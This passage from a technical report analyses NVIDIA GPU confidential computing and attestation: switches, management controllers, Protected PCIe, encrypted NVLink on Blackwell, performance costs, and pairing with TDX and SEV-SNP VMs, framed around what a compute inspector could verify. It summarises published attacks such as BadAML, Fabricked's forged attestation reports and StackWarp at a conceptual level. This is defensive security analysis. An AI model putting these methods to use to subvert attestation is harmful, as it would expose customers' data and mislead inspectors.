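| Four NVSwitch chips | They carry the data that GPUs exchange | One report from each switch |
| NVLink wiring | Someone could tap it | None |
| CPUs and their memory | They hold the virtual machine's data and keys | The CPU's own report |
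| Drivers, CUDA and Fabric Manager, which sets up the switches | They control the GPUs and the routes between them | At best, the CPU's report |
| Host operating system and hypervisor | They can stop a virtual machine, and can read it if it is not confidential | Not in the GPU or switch reports |
| Motherboard firmware | It starts the CPUs | Depends on the server maker |
| Management controller | It controls power, firmware updates and a remote console | Depends on the server maker |
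| Network cards | They carry data to other servers | Some cards sign their own reports |

NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists several of the company's network cards, including the ConnectX-7, as able to sign reports. A server with other network cards may have no signed reports from them.

### What travels between the GPUs

GPUs that share a model have to exchange intermediate results constantly. Suppose two GPUs split the small layer from the earlier training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and weights 3 and 4. One GPU computes 1 × 3 = 3 and the other computes 2 × 4 = 8. They then exchange these results and add them to get the layer's output, 11.

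Anyone who can read the link learns both partial results, and changing the 8 to a 9 in transit changes the output to 12, even though both GPUs are running the right program on genuine firmware. A real model split this way exchanges millions of numbers in every layer.

### Protected PCIe

In the single-GPU confidential mode, Nvidia does not trust NVLink or the switches. According to Nvidia's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, the sending GPU's copy engine would have to encrypt all data sent over NVLink, and the receiving GPU's copy engine would have to decrypt it. Alibaba Cloud says that in its confidential instances, a firewall in the GPU stops other GPUs from accessing that GPU's memory.

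Encrypting with the copy engines slows the exchange down. Nvidia therefore offers a separate mode, Protected PCIe, for servers with eight H100s or H200s. This mode still encrypts traffic over PCIe, the general-purpose connection between CPU and GPU, but not traffic over NVLink. In its announcement, Nvidia says it removed the NVLink encryption for performance reasons.

All eight GPUs and all four switches go to one confidential VM. This makes the missing encryption less dangerous, because no other customer has a GPU on the same links. The remaining ways to get at the data are to compromise a switch or tap the wiring. Nvidia deals with the first by attesting the switches as well as the GPUs.

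In the thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user of Nvidia's developer forum asked about the second. The respondent confirmed that a physical attacker could read data on these links, but listed some obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment that can decode it is probably hard to obtain. The attacker would also have to modify the circuit board, and tapping the link might disturb the signal enough to slow transfers or corrupt data noticeably. The respondent called the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

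These obstacles should stop a dishonest technician with ten minutes in the server room. They would matter less to an attacker who owns the server and can take it apart and practise on a spare. Nvidia's stated goals don't rule out the attack either. Nertney and Mandakolathur promise protection against devices placed on "buses such as PCIe and DDR memory" but don't mention NVLink.

Protected PCIe also has a weakness in its encryption. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its August release notes that the mode can't replace its encryption keys while the VM is running. A long job therefore encrypts a lot of data with the same keys, which helps an attacker who records the traffic and tries to break them. If the counter that makes each message's encryption different runs out, transfers fail and the application crashes. The remedy for both problems is to shut the VM down and start it again, which would be inconvenient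 in the middle of a training run.

### Attesting the GPUs and the switches

NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the order of the checks in Protected PCIe mode:

1. The verification tool counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each one is set up for confidential computing.
2. It collects a report from each GPU and has them verified, either on the same machine or by Nvidia's cloud service.
3. If the GPUs pass, it does the same for the switches.
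4. If the switches pass, it checks the topology, meaning which devices have links to which.
5. It sets the GPUs to READY.

The rules for passing come with the tool, and users can't configure them. A relying party that wants to require a newer firmware version than Nvidia does would have to check the detailed results separately.

The final step is weaker than it looks. An administrator can apparently set READY without attestation. Also, according to the August 2025 release notes, it is the driver that blocks work until the GPU is READY, so an owner who modified the driver might be able to remove that block.

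NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists results similar to a GPU's, including checks on the certificates, signature, nonce and measurements. A switch has one reference file, for its BIOS, while a GPU has two. The current version of the results also shows whether secure boot was on and whether debugging was off. Version 2.0 leaves out both, although some NVIDIA software still supports that version.

The switch's report, like the GPU's, would not reveal an attacker who took over the firmware while it was running. In Protected PCIe mode, that attacker could read everything that passed through the switch.

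### Encrypted NVLink on Blackwell

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has encryption hardware in NVLink. A switch then handles only encrypted data, so neither a tap on the wiring nor a compromised switch should reveal the contents.

Blackwell hardware was available well before customers could use encrypted NVLink between GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the feature for up to eight Blackwell GPUs in a white paper dated August 2025, but the release notes from the same month limit Blackwell to one GPU per confidential VM and describe the limit as temporary. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption*, a user who gave eight GPUs to a confidential VM found that NVLink did not appear. Nvidia promised support in a later release, and the user eventually confirmed that eight B200s worked with full encryption on version 590 of the driver. By July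 2026, Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed the feature for the B200 and the newer B300.

The forum respondent had said that performance would not degrade. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports performance tests on a server with eight B200s and an Intel CPU. Each test ran with confidential mode on and off, using the same disks and GPUs.

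| Test | Mode off | Mode on | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up results across four GPUs | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% slower |
| Exchanging data among four GPUs | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 13% slower |
| Small write to another GPU | 3.7 μs | 14.5 μs | About 4 times as long |
| Training step, 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% longer |
| The same model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% longer |
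| Training step, a second model of about 43 billion parameters | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% longer |

Asad and Grunseid give the difference in the first two rows as 10%, but the speeds they report give the percentages shown here. When all eight GPUs served a 229-billion-parameter model, throughput fell by about 3% for long answers and 14% for short ones. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and they assumed the system was secure.

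In Nvidia's tests on the B300, inference throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%. The company advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings it tested lost 2% or less.

Confidential mode slows training more than inference because the GPUs spend more of their time exchanging data during training. If training took 13% longer, a 90-day run would take about 102 days. An owner would notice that, and anyone proposing a rule that required confidential mode would have to justify the delay. The slowdown could be larger for a very large run, which needs many servers. Confidential mode stops network cards from reading GPU memory directly, as they usually do, so data sent between servers has to go through the CPU at each end. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers.

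### The management controller

A management controller, or BMC, is a separate small computer on a server's motherboard. It has its own memory and network connection, and administrators use it to repair or restart the server remotely. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it normally offers a virtual screen and keyboard for the main machine, power control, firmware updates, and information about the GPUs, including their performance counters. They say the consequences could be "catastrophic" if an attacker gained this access.

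They then claim that confidential mode solves the problem for the GPU. In this mode, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block every path from the controller to a customer's data and limit its other paths to "an anonymous card health-only level of detail". The mode also disables JTAG, an interface for debugging chips.

This is the manufacturer's description of its own product, and it doesn't list the readings that remain. Such a list would be useful because Gu and colleagues found unexplained registers that the host could still read, although their scan did not test the controller's access.

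Attackers have had opportunities to take over these controllers. In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the controller firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. The flaw let anyone who could reach the controller over the network bypass its login, and it received the maximum severity score of 10. Eclypsium confirmed it on HPE's Cray XD670, a server that holds eight H100s. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited.

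Supermicro, another maker of eight-GPU servers, had a flaw in how its controllers checked new firmware. The controller verified a signature, but the table listing which regions to hash came from the uploaded file itself. Supermicro fixed one flaw in this check in January 2025 (CVE-2024-10237). In September, the security company Binarly showed that the check could still be bypassed (CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198). An attacker could add a false table that pointed to a clean copy of the original firmware, so the controller checked the copy and installed the altered version. The attacker first needed administrator access to the controller, which a server's owner already has.

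Measurement would help with only one of these cases. If a separate chip hashed the controller's firmware, altered Supermicro firmware should produce a different hash. Bypassing the MegaRAC login would leave the hash unchanged, because the attacker would be using genuine firmware.

The next table compares what an attacker who controls the BMC could do. The right-hand column assumes that Nvidia's claim is correct and that the CPU protects the confidential VM.

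| Action | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the host through the remote console | Possible, which exposes the customer's data | Possible, but the host can't read the VM |
| Read the GPU's performance counters | Possible | Blocked |
| Install altered GPU firmware | Secure boot should reject it | Secure boot should reject it |
| Install an old GPU firmware version with a valid signature | Possible unless the GPU blocks old versions | The same, but a fresh report would show the version |
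| Turn confidential mode off | Not applicable | Possible through the host at the next reset, but a fresh report would show it |
| Cut the power | Possible | Possible |
| Falsify temperature or power readings | Possible | Possible |

Nvidia treats an attack that cuts the power as out of scope. Such an attack is a nuisance for a customer, but an owner could use it to explain to an inspector why a GPU had not responded.

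The falsified readings in the last row also matter, because power draw is one of the few signs of activity that might remain visible in confidential mode. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, a B200 drew between about 540 and 730 watts while serving a model, and 960 watts during a training run without confidential mode. They used different models for the two tasks, and a busier inference server might well draw as much as a training job. But a GPU that is supposed to be idle shouldn't draw several hundred watts. An inspector would want to measure power at the power supply, because the owner controls the BMC and can change its readings without exploiting a security flaw.

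### Racks, where the controller collects the reports

NVIDIA's larger systems connect GPUs across a whole rack. In one of these, the Blackwell-based GB200, the switches are in separate trays, each with its own BMC. According to NVIDIA's attestation guide, five security chips in each tray measure firmware: one each for the BMC, a programmable logic chip, the tray's CPU and the two NVSwitches. A TPM covers the bootloaders and some start-up settings.

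An outside verifier can request the five security chips' reports through the BMC. The BMC can't forge the reports, because it doesn't have the chips' signing keys, but it can delay or omit reports. One of the commands for requesting a report also makes the nonce optional, and the BMC generates one if the verifier doesn't supply it. The verifier should always send its own nonce, because a compromised BMC could otherwise reuse an old one and return the validly signed report that contains it.

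The chip that covers the BMC measures the contents of the BMC's flash memory. This is better than not measuring the BMC at all, but it does not cover what happens in the BMC's working memory after startup.

Nvidia has published less about Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* calls Rubin the third generation of its confidential computing, and the company's device-attestation guide lists the NVLink 6 switch chip as able to sign reports. Neither statement shows how a relying party would check a complete Rubin rack.

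### Thirteen reports from one server

A relying party that wants to check the HGX H100 server needs at least thirteen reports: eight from the GPUs, four from the switches and one from the CPU. It also has to know that they come from the same period and the same server.

Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a sample run in which Nvidia's tool generates one nonce for the eight GPUs and another for the four switches. The tool runs inside the virtual machine and prints a table that lists "SUCCESS" for every stage. That is enough for a customer who runs the tool, but an inspector who received only the table would have no evidence of when the devices signed anything, or whether the tool had run at all.

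It would be better for the inspector to choose the nonce. If they send the same one to all thirteen devices at 14:00:00 and the last report arrives at 14:00:05, each signature is at most five seconds old. Intel's attestation service comes close to this. One request can combine the CPU's report with those of up to eight GPUs, and both GPUs in Intel's sample result have the same nonce (Intel, 2026). Intel verifies the CPU's part and normally forwards the GPUs' part to Nvidia.

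A common nonce shows that the signatures are recent, but not when the measurements were taken. If seven GPUs started on Monday and a technician replaced the eighth on Wednesday, all thirteen signatures could still be fresh on Thursday. Neither Nvidia's list of switch results nor the GPU results in Intel's sample include the time of the last reset. Frequent checks would narrow down when a GPU was replaced, since the new GPU would have a different identity in the next report. The August 2025 release notes recommend regular attestation, but Nvidia's July 2026 post describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event".

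Nvidia relies on the topology check to establish that the devices belong together. The switch results can include an identifier for the switch and one for each of its links to a GPU. Nvidia does not describe the comparison, but the check presumably matches these identifiers with what the GPUs report. If one of the eight GPU reports came from a GPU in the next rack, its identifier would be missing from the switches' lists. However, the identifiers are optional, and version 2.0 of the results doesn't include them.

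Even a complete set of identifiers only ties the GPUs to the switches, because none of the identifiers refers to the CPU or the motherboard. Eight GPUs and four switches from a different server would also match each other.

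## Pairing the GPU with a confidential virtual machine

In confidential mode, an H100 works only with a CPU that can protect a whole virtual machine. The CPU's report should cover much of what the GPU's report leaves out, especially the GPU driver. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential VMs, therefore treats the CPU as the starting point for trust in the GPU. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), the security company CENSUS describes testing this pairing on Google Cloud, using a VM with Intel's TDX and one H100.

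### What the CPU isolates and measures

TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both encrypt a VM's memory with a key that the host never has. Gu and colleagues explain that each VM gets its own temporary key, and that circuitry in the CPU's memory controller encrypts and decrypts the data. The host still decides when the VM runs and can stop it at any time, but it shouldn't be able to read or alter the VM's private memory. On Intel CPUs, a small piece of Intel software called the TDX module enforces this. AMD relies heavily on the Reverse Map Table, which records which VM owns each page of memory. *RMPocalypse* (2025) describes this table as one of SEV-SNP's main protections against the hypervisor.

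Intel's version of the attestation report, the quote, includes these fields:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | A hash of the TDX module |
| MRTD | A hash of the VM's initial contents, normally its virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 to RTMR2 | Measurements of later boot stages, such as the kernel |
| RTMR3 | Measurements that software in the VM chooses to add |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes chosen by the VM, usually including a nonce |
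| Attributes | Settings such as whether the VM allows debugging |

The four RTMRs (run-time measurement registers) work like the registers in a TPM.

The VM needs a quoting enclave to sign its quotes. This enclave is a protected program that Intel signs and the cloud provider runs outside the VM. The TDX module gives the VM a local report, which only software on the same machine can check. The enclave converts this report into a quote and signs it. Certificates link the enclave's signing key to Intel.

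AMD CPUs have a separate security processor that signs the attestation report. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* says that on the company's AMD machines, this report covers only the hardware and firmware, while the evidence about the bootloader and kernel comes from a TPM that Google emulates in software. On its Intel machines, the TDX quote covers the whole boot chain using hardware-backed registers. A relying party that distrusts Google therefore learns more from the Intel machine.

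### The combined check

A complete check of the VM and its H100 goes roughly as follows:

1. The TDX module hashes the VM's initial contents, and each boot stage then measures the next into the registers.
2. The GPU driver loads inside the VM, starts the GPU's firmware and agrees on session keys with the GSP.
3. Software in the VM sends the GPU a nonce and has the GPU's report verified.
4. A remote client sends the VM another nonce. The VM creates a key pair and a certificate, puts the nonce and a hash of the certificate into REPORTDATA, and returns the certificate with a signed quote.
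5. The client verifies the quote, compares its measurements with the reference values, and opens an encrypted connection to the server that holds the certificate's key.
6. If the GPU has passed too, the client sends its data.

CENSUS checked the GPU after the quote, and the VM sent the result over the encrypted connection. Without the certificate hash, the host could pass on a genuine VM's quote and then answer the client's connection itself.

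The client never communicates with the GPU directly. In CENSUS's version, the VM even generates the GPU's nonce. The client accepts the GPU's result because it comes from software the client has checked through the quote, and relies on that software to have requested evidence from a GPU in the same machine. A mistake in measuring the VM therefore also undermines the evidence about the GPU.

Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates, but Gu and colleagues found that on the H100 the driver and the GSP agree on keys during start-up, before the verifier requests a report. The remote check therefore works only if the client withholds its data until both devices have passed.

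### Finding the altered driver

Pairing the GPU with a confidential VM can close the gap that let a modified driver pass Nvidia's attestation, but it does not do so automatically. A basic quote covers the virtual firmware and the kernel but not the driver, which is a file on the VM's disk, because TDX does not hash the disk.

Linux has a feature called dm-verity that extends the measurements to a read-only disk by arranging hashes of its blocks in a tree. Suppose a disk has four blocks with hashes 11, 25, 42 and 63, and the driver is in the third block. With the toy hash used earlier, the remainder after division by 97, the tree is

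H(1125) = 58, H(4263) = 92, root = H(5892) = 72.

If someone alters the driver and its block's hash becomes 43, the second pair's hash becomes H(4363) = 95, and the root becomes H(5895) = 75.

The root hash can go in the kernel's start-up settings, which the boot process measures. Someone who alters the driver must then either put the new root hash in the settings, which changes the quote, or keep the old one, in which case the kernel refuses to read the altered block.

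IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture), another Linux feature, measures individual files. The kernel hashes a file when a program opens or runs it, adds the hash to a log and extends a register. This suits disks whose contents have to change, but the relying party needs a reference value for every file in the log.

Google Cloud recommends Secure Boot, which lets the VM load only GPU drivers that the Linux distribution has signed. Secure Boot should have rejected the module that the forum user compiled. Google describes this as driver attestation, but a signature check alone gives a remote party no evidence. An inspector would need proof that Secure Boot was on, and a minimum driver version.

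CENSUS used a script to install the driver when the VM first started. In a setup like this, the quote can match every reference value without covering the driver, unless IMA or a similar tool records it.

### Naming the application

The CPU's quote could also distinguish the H100's inference in the morning from its training in the afternoon if software in the VM extended RTMR3 with a hash of each application before starting it. For example, the inference server's hash might be 31 and the training program's 58.

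| Evidence | 10:00 | 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware and kernel | Same | Same |
| RTMR3 | H(0031) = 31 | H(3158) = 54 |
| Log of applications | Inference server | Inference server, training program |
| GPU firmware measurements | Same | Same |

The owner can't remove the second entry while the VM is running, but restarting the VM clears it. If the owner restarts the VM at 17:00 and starts only the inference server, the 18:00 quote has 31 in RTMR3 again. An inspector would have to check often enough to see the training program's entry, or treat every restart as a gap in the record.

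In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built a fuller system for attesting applications. The system adds a module to the VM's kernel, and the boot process measures this module with the rest of the kernel. The module hashes the AI application, signs the result and sends it to a service that has already checked the CPU and GPU reports. The service gives decryption keys only to an approved application.

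This did not measurably slow an 8-billion-parameter language model on an H200. However, the researchers reported that the confidential VM and GPU on their own reduced throughput by 35.0% to 62.8%, depending on the batch size, with short inputs and answers. This is far more than the 4–8% that Chrapek and colleagues measured on H100s.

Schambach and colleagues designed ENCLAVEX to protect customers from the administrators of Kubernetes, a common system for managing applications on many servers. These administrators can open a root shell inside a confidential VM with an ordinary management command. ENCLAVEX therefore gives the keys only to the approved application and disables memory dumps.

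Withholding keys protects a customer's encrypted model, but it wouldn't stop an owner from training a model on their own data. An inspector would need a VM image that prevented administrators from starting unmeasured programs. The measurements would also have to include scripts and settings, because many AI applications use the same Python interpreter, and its hash shows very little about the job.

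### The test on Google Cloud

CENSUS had early access to Google's confidential VMs with H100s. It built an Ubuntu image, calculated some of the measurements in advance and compared them with a real quote. RTMR1 matched, and a Google tool reproduced MRTD. CENSUS did not calculate RTMR0, which is harder to predict. Nvidia's cloud service verified the GPU's report.

Intel's service for checking the CPU and GPU in one request did not work on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems, so CENSUS had to write its own client and server to connect the two checks. In April 2025, customers could therefore combine the CPU and GPU attestations, but they had to build the connection themselves. Installing version 565 of the GPU driver instead of the recommended 550 also crashed the VM's kernel.

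Google's current documentation still gives separate instructions for the CPU and the GPU. Google's verification service accepts only machines with AMD's SEV, so customers using Intel's TDX have to use another verifier. Intel now recommends the combined request for confidential GPUs and supports it on customers' own hardware and on "certain" clouds, which it doesn't name. Neither company's documentation settles whether the combined request now works on Google Cloud.

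One of Google's instructions explains how to collect a GPU report with a chosen nonce, save it to a file and verify it separately. This would improve on CENSUS's procedure because a remote party could supply the nonce and check the file on its own computer, instead of relying on the VM to verify the GPU's report.

Google also warns that GPU attestation may fail because of a mismatch in record 9, without explaining what that record measures. Google and Nvidia are working on a fix. In the meantime the user has to stop the VM completely and start it again, because a reboot from inside the VM doesn't help. An inspector could mistake this failure for tampering, like the one on GPUs with repaired memory. Stopping the VM also clears RTMR3, which holds the record of which applications had run.

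### What the relying party now has to trust

With the GPU alone, the relying party depended mostly on Nvidia. The pairing adds Intel, Google and the software inside the VM.

| Part | Who supplies it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| TDX module | Intel | Its hash, although CENSUS found no official way to reproduce it |
| Quoting enclave | Intel | CENSUS rebuilt one version from source and got the same hash |
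| Virtual firmware | Google | The published program and its signed measurement, but not the source code |
| ACPI tables, which describe the VM's hardware | The host | Possibly a measurement, but without reference values from Google |
| Guest kernel, GPU driver and applications | Whoever builds the VM image | Hashes, if the image is set up to measure them |
| Verification services | Intel and Nvidia | Their results, by comparison with the original reports |

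The guest kernel matters more than on an ordinary server, because the VM configures the GPU and holds the keys to its traffic. An attacker who takes over the kernel can configure the GPU and use those keys without breaking into the GPU itself.

The virtual firmware is a particular weakness on Google Cloud. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, confirms that outsiders still can't rebuild Google's firmware from source. The post adds that the quote contains no signature from Google, so anyone can run the published firmware on their own TDX machine and obtain a similar quote. The measurements therefore don't show that the machine is in one of Google's guarded data centres. This matters because a person with physical access can extract CPU signing keys with cheap equipment.

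CENSUS warns clients not to accept a result from Intel's verification service without comparing it with the original quote. A client who skips this step is trusting the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found a bug during its tests that showed this risk was real. Clients can also verify the quote without the service, using certificates and revocation lists that Intel publishes.

Trust in Intel as the manufacturer is harder to avoid. According to CENSUS, Intel can derive the private key that certifies a machine's attestation key, so it could produce a valid signature for a false quote, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. Checking the measurements by hand would not reveal the forgery, because a forger would fill in the expected values. A treaty inspector from a rival country might worry about this risk more than a cloud customer would.

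The quote is also of limited use if the CPU's isolation fails, as it has in attacks on AMD processors. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes one such attack.

### BadAML: an attack through the hardware description

The host has to describe a VM's hardware to it, normally through tables in a standard format called ACPI. The tables can contain small programs in a language called AML. The VM's kernel runs these programs, and they can read and write memory. On an ordinary server this isn't a problem, because the VM already has to trust its host.

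Takekoshi, Mori and colleagues (2025), in *BadAML*, used these programs to break into confidential VMs. The attack proceeds in three steps:

1. The VM starts with genuine firmware, and the CPU measures it.
2. The host supplies an ACPI table containing a malicious AML program.
3. The VM's kernel runs the program, which writes the host's code into the kernel's own memory.

Memory encryption does not prevent this attack, because the write comes from inside the VM. The attack also leaves the attestation unchanged. The researchers demonstrated it on Linux and Windows, and it does not depend on a flaw specific to one maker's CPUs.

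On a machine with an H100, the injected code could copy the GPU's session keys or change the driver in memory. It could also make the VM start a training program without recording it in RTMR3. The GPU's report and the CPU's quote could still match their reference values. This matters to an inspector because the owner under suspicion may also control the host.

Measuring the tables would help in principle. According to the Ritual post, Intel's firmware design can record them in RTMR0, but Google publishes no signed reference values for them. RTMR0 is also the register that CENSUS did not calculate. Takekoshi and colleagues ask who would audit tables from an untrusted cloud, even if the tables were measured.

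They suggest restricting what AML programs can do. Each page of a confidential VM's memory has a setting that shows whether the CPU encrypts it. The kernel's code and data are in encrypted pages, while the VM communicates with devices through unencrypted ones. Their sandbox therefore lets AML programs access only unencrypted pages.

The Linux version took 396 lines of code. The researchers tested the sandbox on 18 confidential VM configurations from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, with both Intel and AMD CPUs. It blocked the attack, and legitimate AML programs still worked. Each memory access by an AML program took 14.7% longer on Linux and 75.8% longer on Windows, but these accesses are few and happen mostly during boot.

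Corgea's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* records the BadAML vulnerability in Contrast, which people use to run applications in confidential VMs. Privasys' *[PATCH] ACPI* (2026) proposes a guard for the Linux kernel that works much like the researchers' sandbox. A relying party could require a kernel with such a guard, since the quote already covers the kernel.

### The channel between the VM and the GPU

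Commands and data travel between the VM and the GPU through shared memory, which the host can read and write. Gu and colleagues tested how well Nvidia's encryption protects this traffic, using their modified drivers on a server with AMD CPUs. They also examined the shared memory from the hypervisor.

They found six paths:

| Path | What the host can see or change | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
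| Driver commands to the GSP | Headers and queue positions | Activity leaks, and commands might be out of order, repeated or missing |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | How long each transfer takes | The approximate size leaks |
| Reports of GPU memory faults | A counter that moves when a fault occurs | The timing of faults leaks, at low risk |
| Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | SEC2's queue entries and completion signals | SEC2 might fetch the wrong commands, though signatures may stop it from running altered ones |
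| Clearing of freed GPU memory | Signed but unencrypted commands, and unprotected completion signals | Clearing activity leaks, and the driver might get a false completion signal |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

The path for driver commands had the clearest weaknesses. Gu and colleagues intercepted its traffic and used the codes for 1,588 command types to identify it. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the headers and the queue's bookkeeping data readable.

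A hostile host can find this information with a simple search. The shared memory contains a table of 129 addresses, and the first entry is the address of the table itself. The table always begins at the start of a 4,096-byte page. The host can therefore read the first number in every page until it finds one that equals its own address. The test VMs had 64 GB of memory, which would require at most

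64 × 2³⁰ / 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million checks.

The host can use the table to find the queues. One field in each header gives the number of pieces that make up a command. If there is more than one piece, the host can often guess the type of command. The host can also change the pointers that show which command to read next.

Suppose commands A, B and C are in slots 5, 6 and 7, and the GSP has just finished A. If the host moves the read pointer back to slot 5, the GSP might process A again, and if the host moves it forward to slot 7, the GSP might skip B. The host still can't write a valid command D, because it doesn't have the session key.

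Gu and colleagues present these as possible effects and do not report making the GPU repeat or skip a command. The headers include a sequence number that might help detect a repeated or skipped command. For the timing leak, they recorded 4,394 transfers and found that those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so timing reveals something about a transfer's size but not its contents.

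Their scan of the GPU's registers is similarly limited. It found 1,042 locations that still returned values to the host, which shows that the firewall has openings, but not that anything sensitive gets through. The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the queue information along with the commands.

They did not test the channel with Intel's TDX, but CENSUS found the same number of session keys on its TDX machine: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines. Nvidia's software therefore probably protects the traffic in much the same way on both platforms, although CENSUS did not repeat the tests of the queues.

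For a cloud customer, the confirmed leaks are fairly small compared with an attack like BadAML, which could expose the session keys. The leaks should matter even less to an inspector, because none of them lets the host run its own program on the GPU.

Intel is developing TDX Connect and AMD is developing SEV-TIO to replace the shared buffers. With either, the VM would first check the GPU and then let it read and write the VM's private memory over an encrypted link. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux gained initial support for the link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026.

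This should remove much of the exposed bookkeeping and avoid the extra copying, but it would increase the damage a compromised GPU could do. An attacker who took over the GPU after it passed its check, as GPUBreach did on a workstation card without confidential mode, might be able to reach the VM's private memory directly.

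## Fabricked and StackWarp: software attacks on AMD's confidential VMs

Pairing a GPU with a confidential VM helps only if the CPU keeps the host out of the VM. At the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2026, two teams presented ways for a malicious host to get into VMs protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. Neither attack requires physical access to the server.

### Fabricked: protections that never reach memory

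When the host switches SEV-SNP on, AMD's security processor fills in the Reverse Map Table, which protects VMs' memory from the host. The table is in ordinary memory, so its entries travel there over AMD's Infinity Fabric, which connects the parts of the CPU. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde) showed that the host can divert the entries.

The Infinity Fabric has separate routing rules for memory and for devices such as network cards. The security processor appears to set the memory rules itself and lock them before the CPU's main cores start. The motherboard's firmware sets the device rules and should then send the security processor a request to lock them too. But AMD treats this firmware as untrusted, and SEV-SNP doesn't check its signature. The Fabricked attack removed the request from the firmware, and the device rules stayed open to changes after Linux had started.

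That alone should have been harmless, because SEV-SNP does not use device addresses for anything critical. However, the researchers found that the fabric applies the device rules first to requests from the security processor, even when those requests are meant for memory. The attack uses this in four steps:

1. The host writes its own entries into the memory reserved for the table.
2. It adds a device rule that covers the same addresses and leads away from memory.
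3. It asks the security processor to switch on SEV-SNP. The security processor sends out its entries, which never reach memory, and reports success.
4. The host restores the old rule, and the CPU now uses the host's entries as the table.

Some of the table's entries protect the memory that holds the table itself. The host can mark these entries as writable and then edit the others at any time.

Before it reports success, the security processor maps which addresses belong to memory and which to devices, and confirms that the table is in memory. But it did not check that the device rules were locked, so the host could still change them, which is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap inside the CPU. The security processor's firmware is genuine and has encountered no error, so it signs attestation reports as usual.

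### Forged reports and debug mode

The security processor calculates a VM's measurement once, at launch, and stores it in an encrypted page of memory along with the VM's settings. Only the Reverse Map Table prevents the host from overwriting that page.

To forge a report, the host starts the genuine VM and copies its encrypted measurement. It then starts an altered VM and pastes the copy into that VM's page just before the VM requests a report. The security processor signs the expected measurement together with the relying party's nonce. The signature is valid and fresh, but the measurement is of the genuine VM, not the altered one that requested the report. The host doesn't need to steal a key. Schlüter and colleagues report a 100% success rate.

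The host can also leave the VM unaltered and switch on its debug mode after the relying party has checked it. In this mode the security processor will decrypt and re-encrypt any part of the VM's memory for the host. The host can't read the encrypted setting, but it can overwrite the 16-byte block that contains it. The new block decrypts to effectively random bits, so each attempt has a 50% chance of turning debug mode on. The expected number of attempts is

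1 / 0.5 = 2,

and the researchers needed 1.97 on average over 1,006 experiments. The whole procedure took 1.59 milliseconds on average, and the VM can't detect the failed attempts.

AMD's attestation report includes the debug setting, so a second report might reveal the change. But the VM's request has to pass through the host, which could probably restore the original block before forwarding it.

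The researchers tested one server processor, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's Zen 5 generation, because they had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4. They didn't try the attack on rented cloud machines, where providers restrict firmware changes and a mistake could have disabled the server. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, as affecting "some Zen 5-based products", but it lists fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 series, which go back to Zen 3.

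AMD attributes the flaw to a missing check of the lock. It released the main firmware fixes to server makers between 26 November and 15 December 2025. Schlüter and colleagues had recommended that the security processor check or set the lock itself, then rebuild its map. They also wanted the hardware to route the security processor's requests by the memory rules. AMD does not say whether it changed the routing.

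Intel also treats motherboard firmware as untrusted, but the researchers could not examine Intel's protections because the relevant mechanism is undocumented. An earlier Google review found no such weakness in TDX, although the reviewers complained about the lack of source code and specifications.

### StackWarp: changing a VM while it runs

StackWarp, an attack by Zhang and colleagues at the CISPA research centre in Germany, lets the host take over a VM after start-up without interfering with start-up itself. The host can do this even if the security processor has set up every protection properly and measured the VM correctly.

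Programs keep temporary values, including the addresses where they should continue after function calls, in an area of memory called the stack. The stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. A circuit called the stack engine saves time by tracking the pointer's movements, and an undocumented setting switches this circuit on or off.

The attack depends on simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets one CPU core run two threads at once. Both threads share the setting, but the CPU doesn't synchronise it properly between them. The host can therefore run the VM on one thread and change the setting from the other.

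Suppose the stack pointer is at address 1,000 and the VM stores two 8-byte values. The stack grows downwards, so the pointer should move to 984. If the host switches the stack engine off at the right moment, the CPU stores the values but the pointer stays at 1,000. When the host switches the engine back on, the pointer moves by the missing 16 bytes all at once. Until then, the VM may read the wrong value or return to the wrong part of a program. The StackWarp paper reports single shifts of up to 640 bytes.

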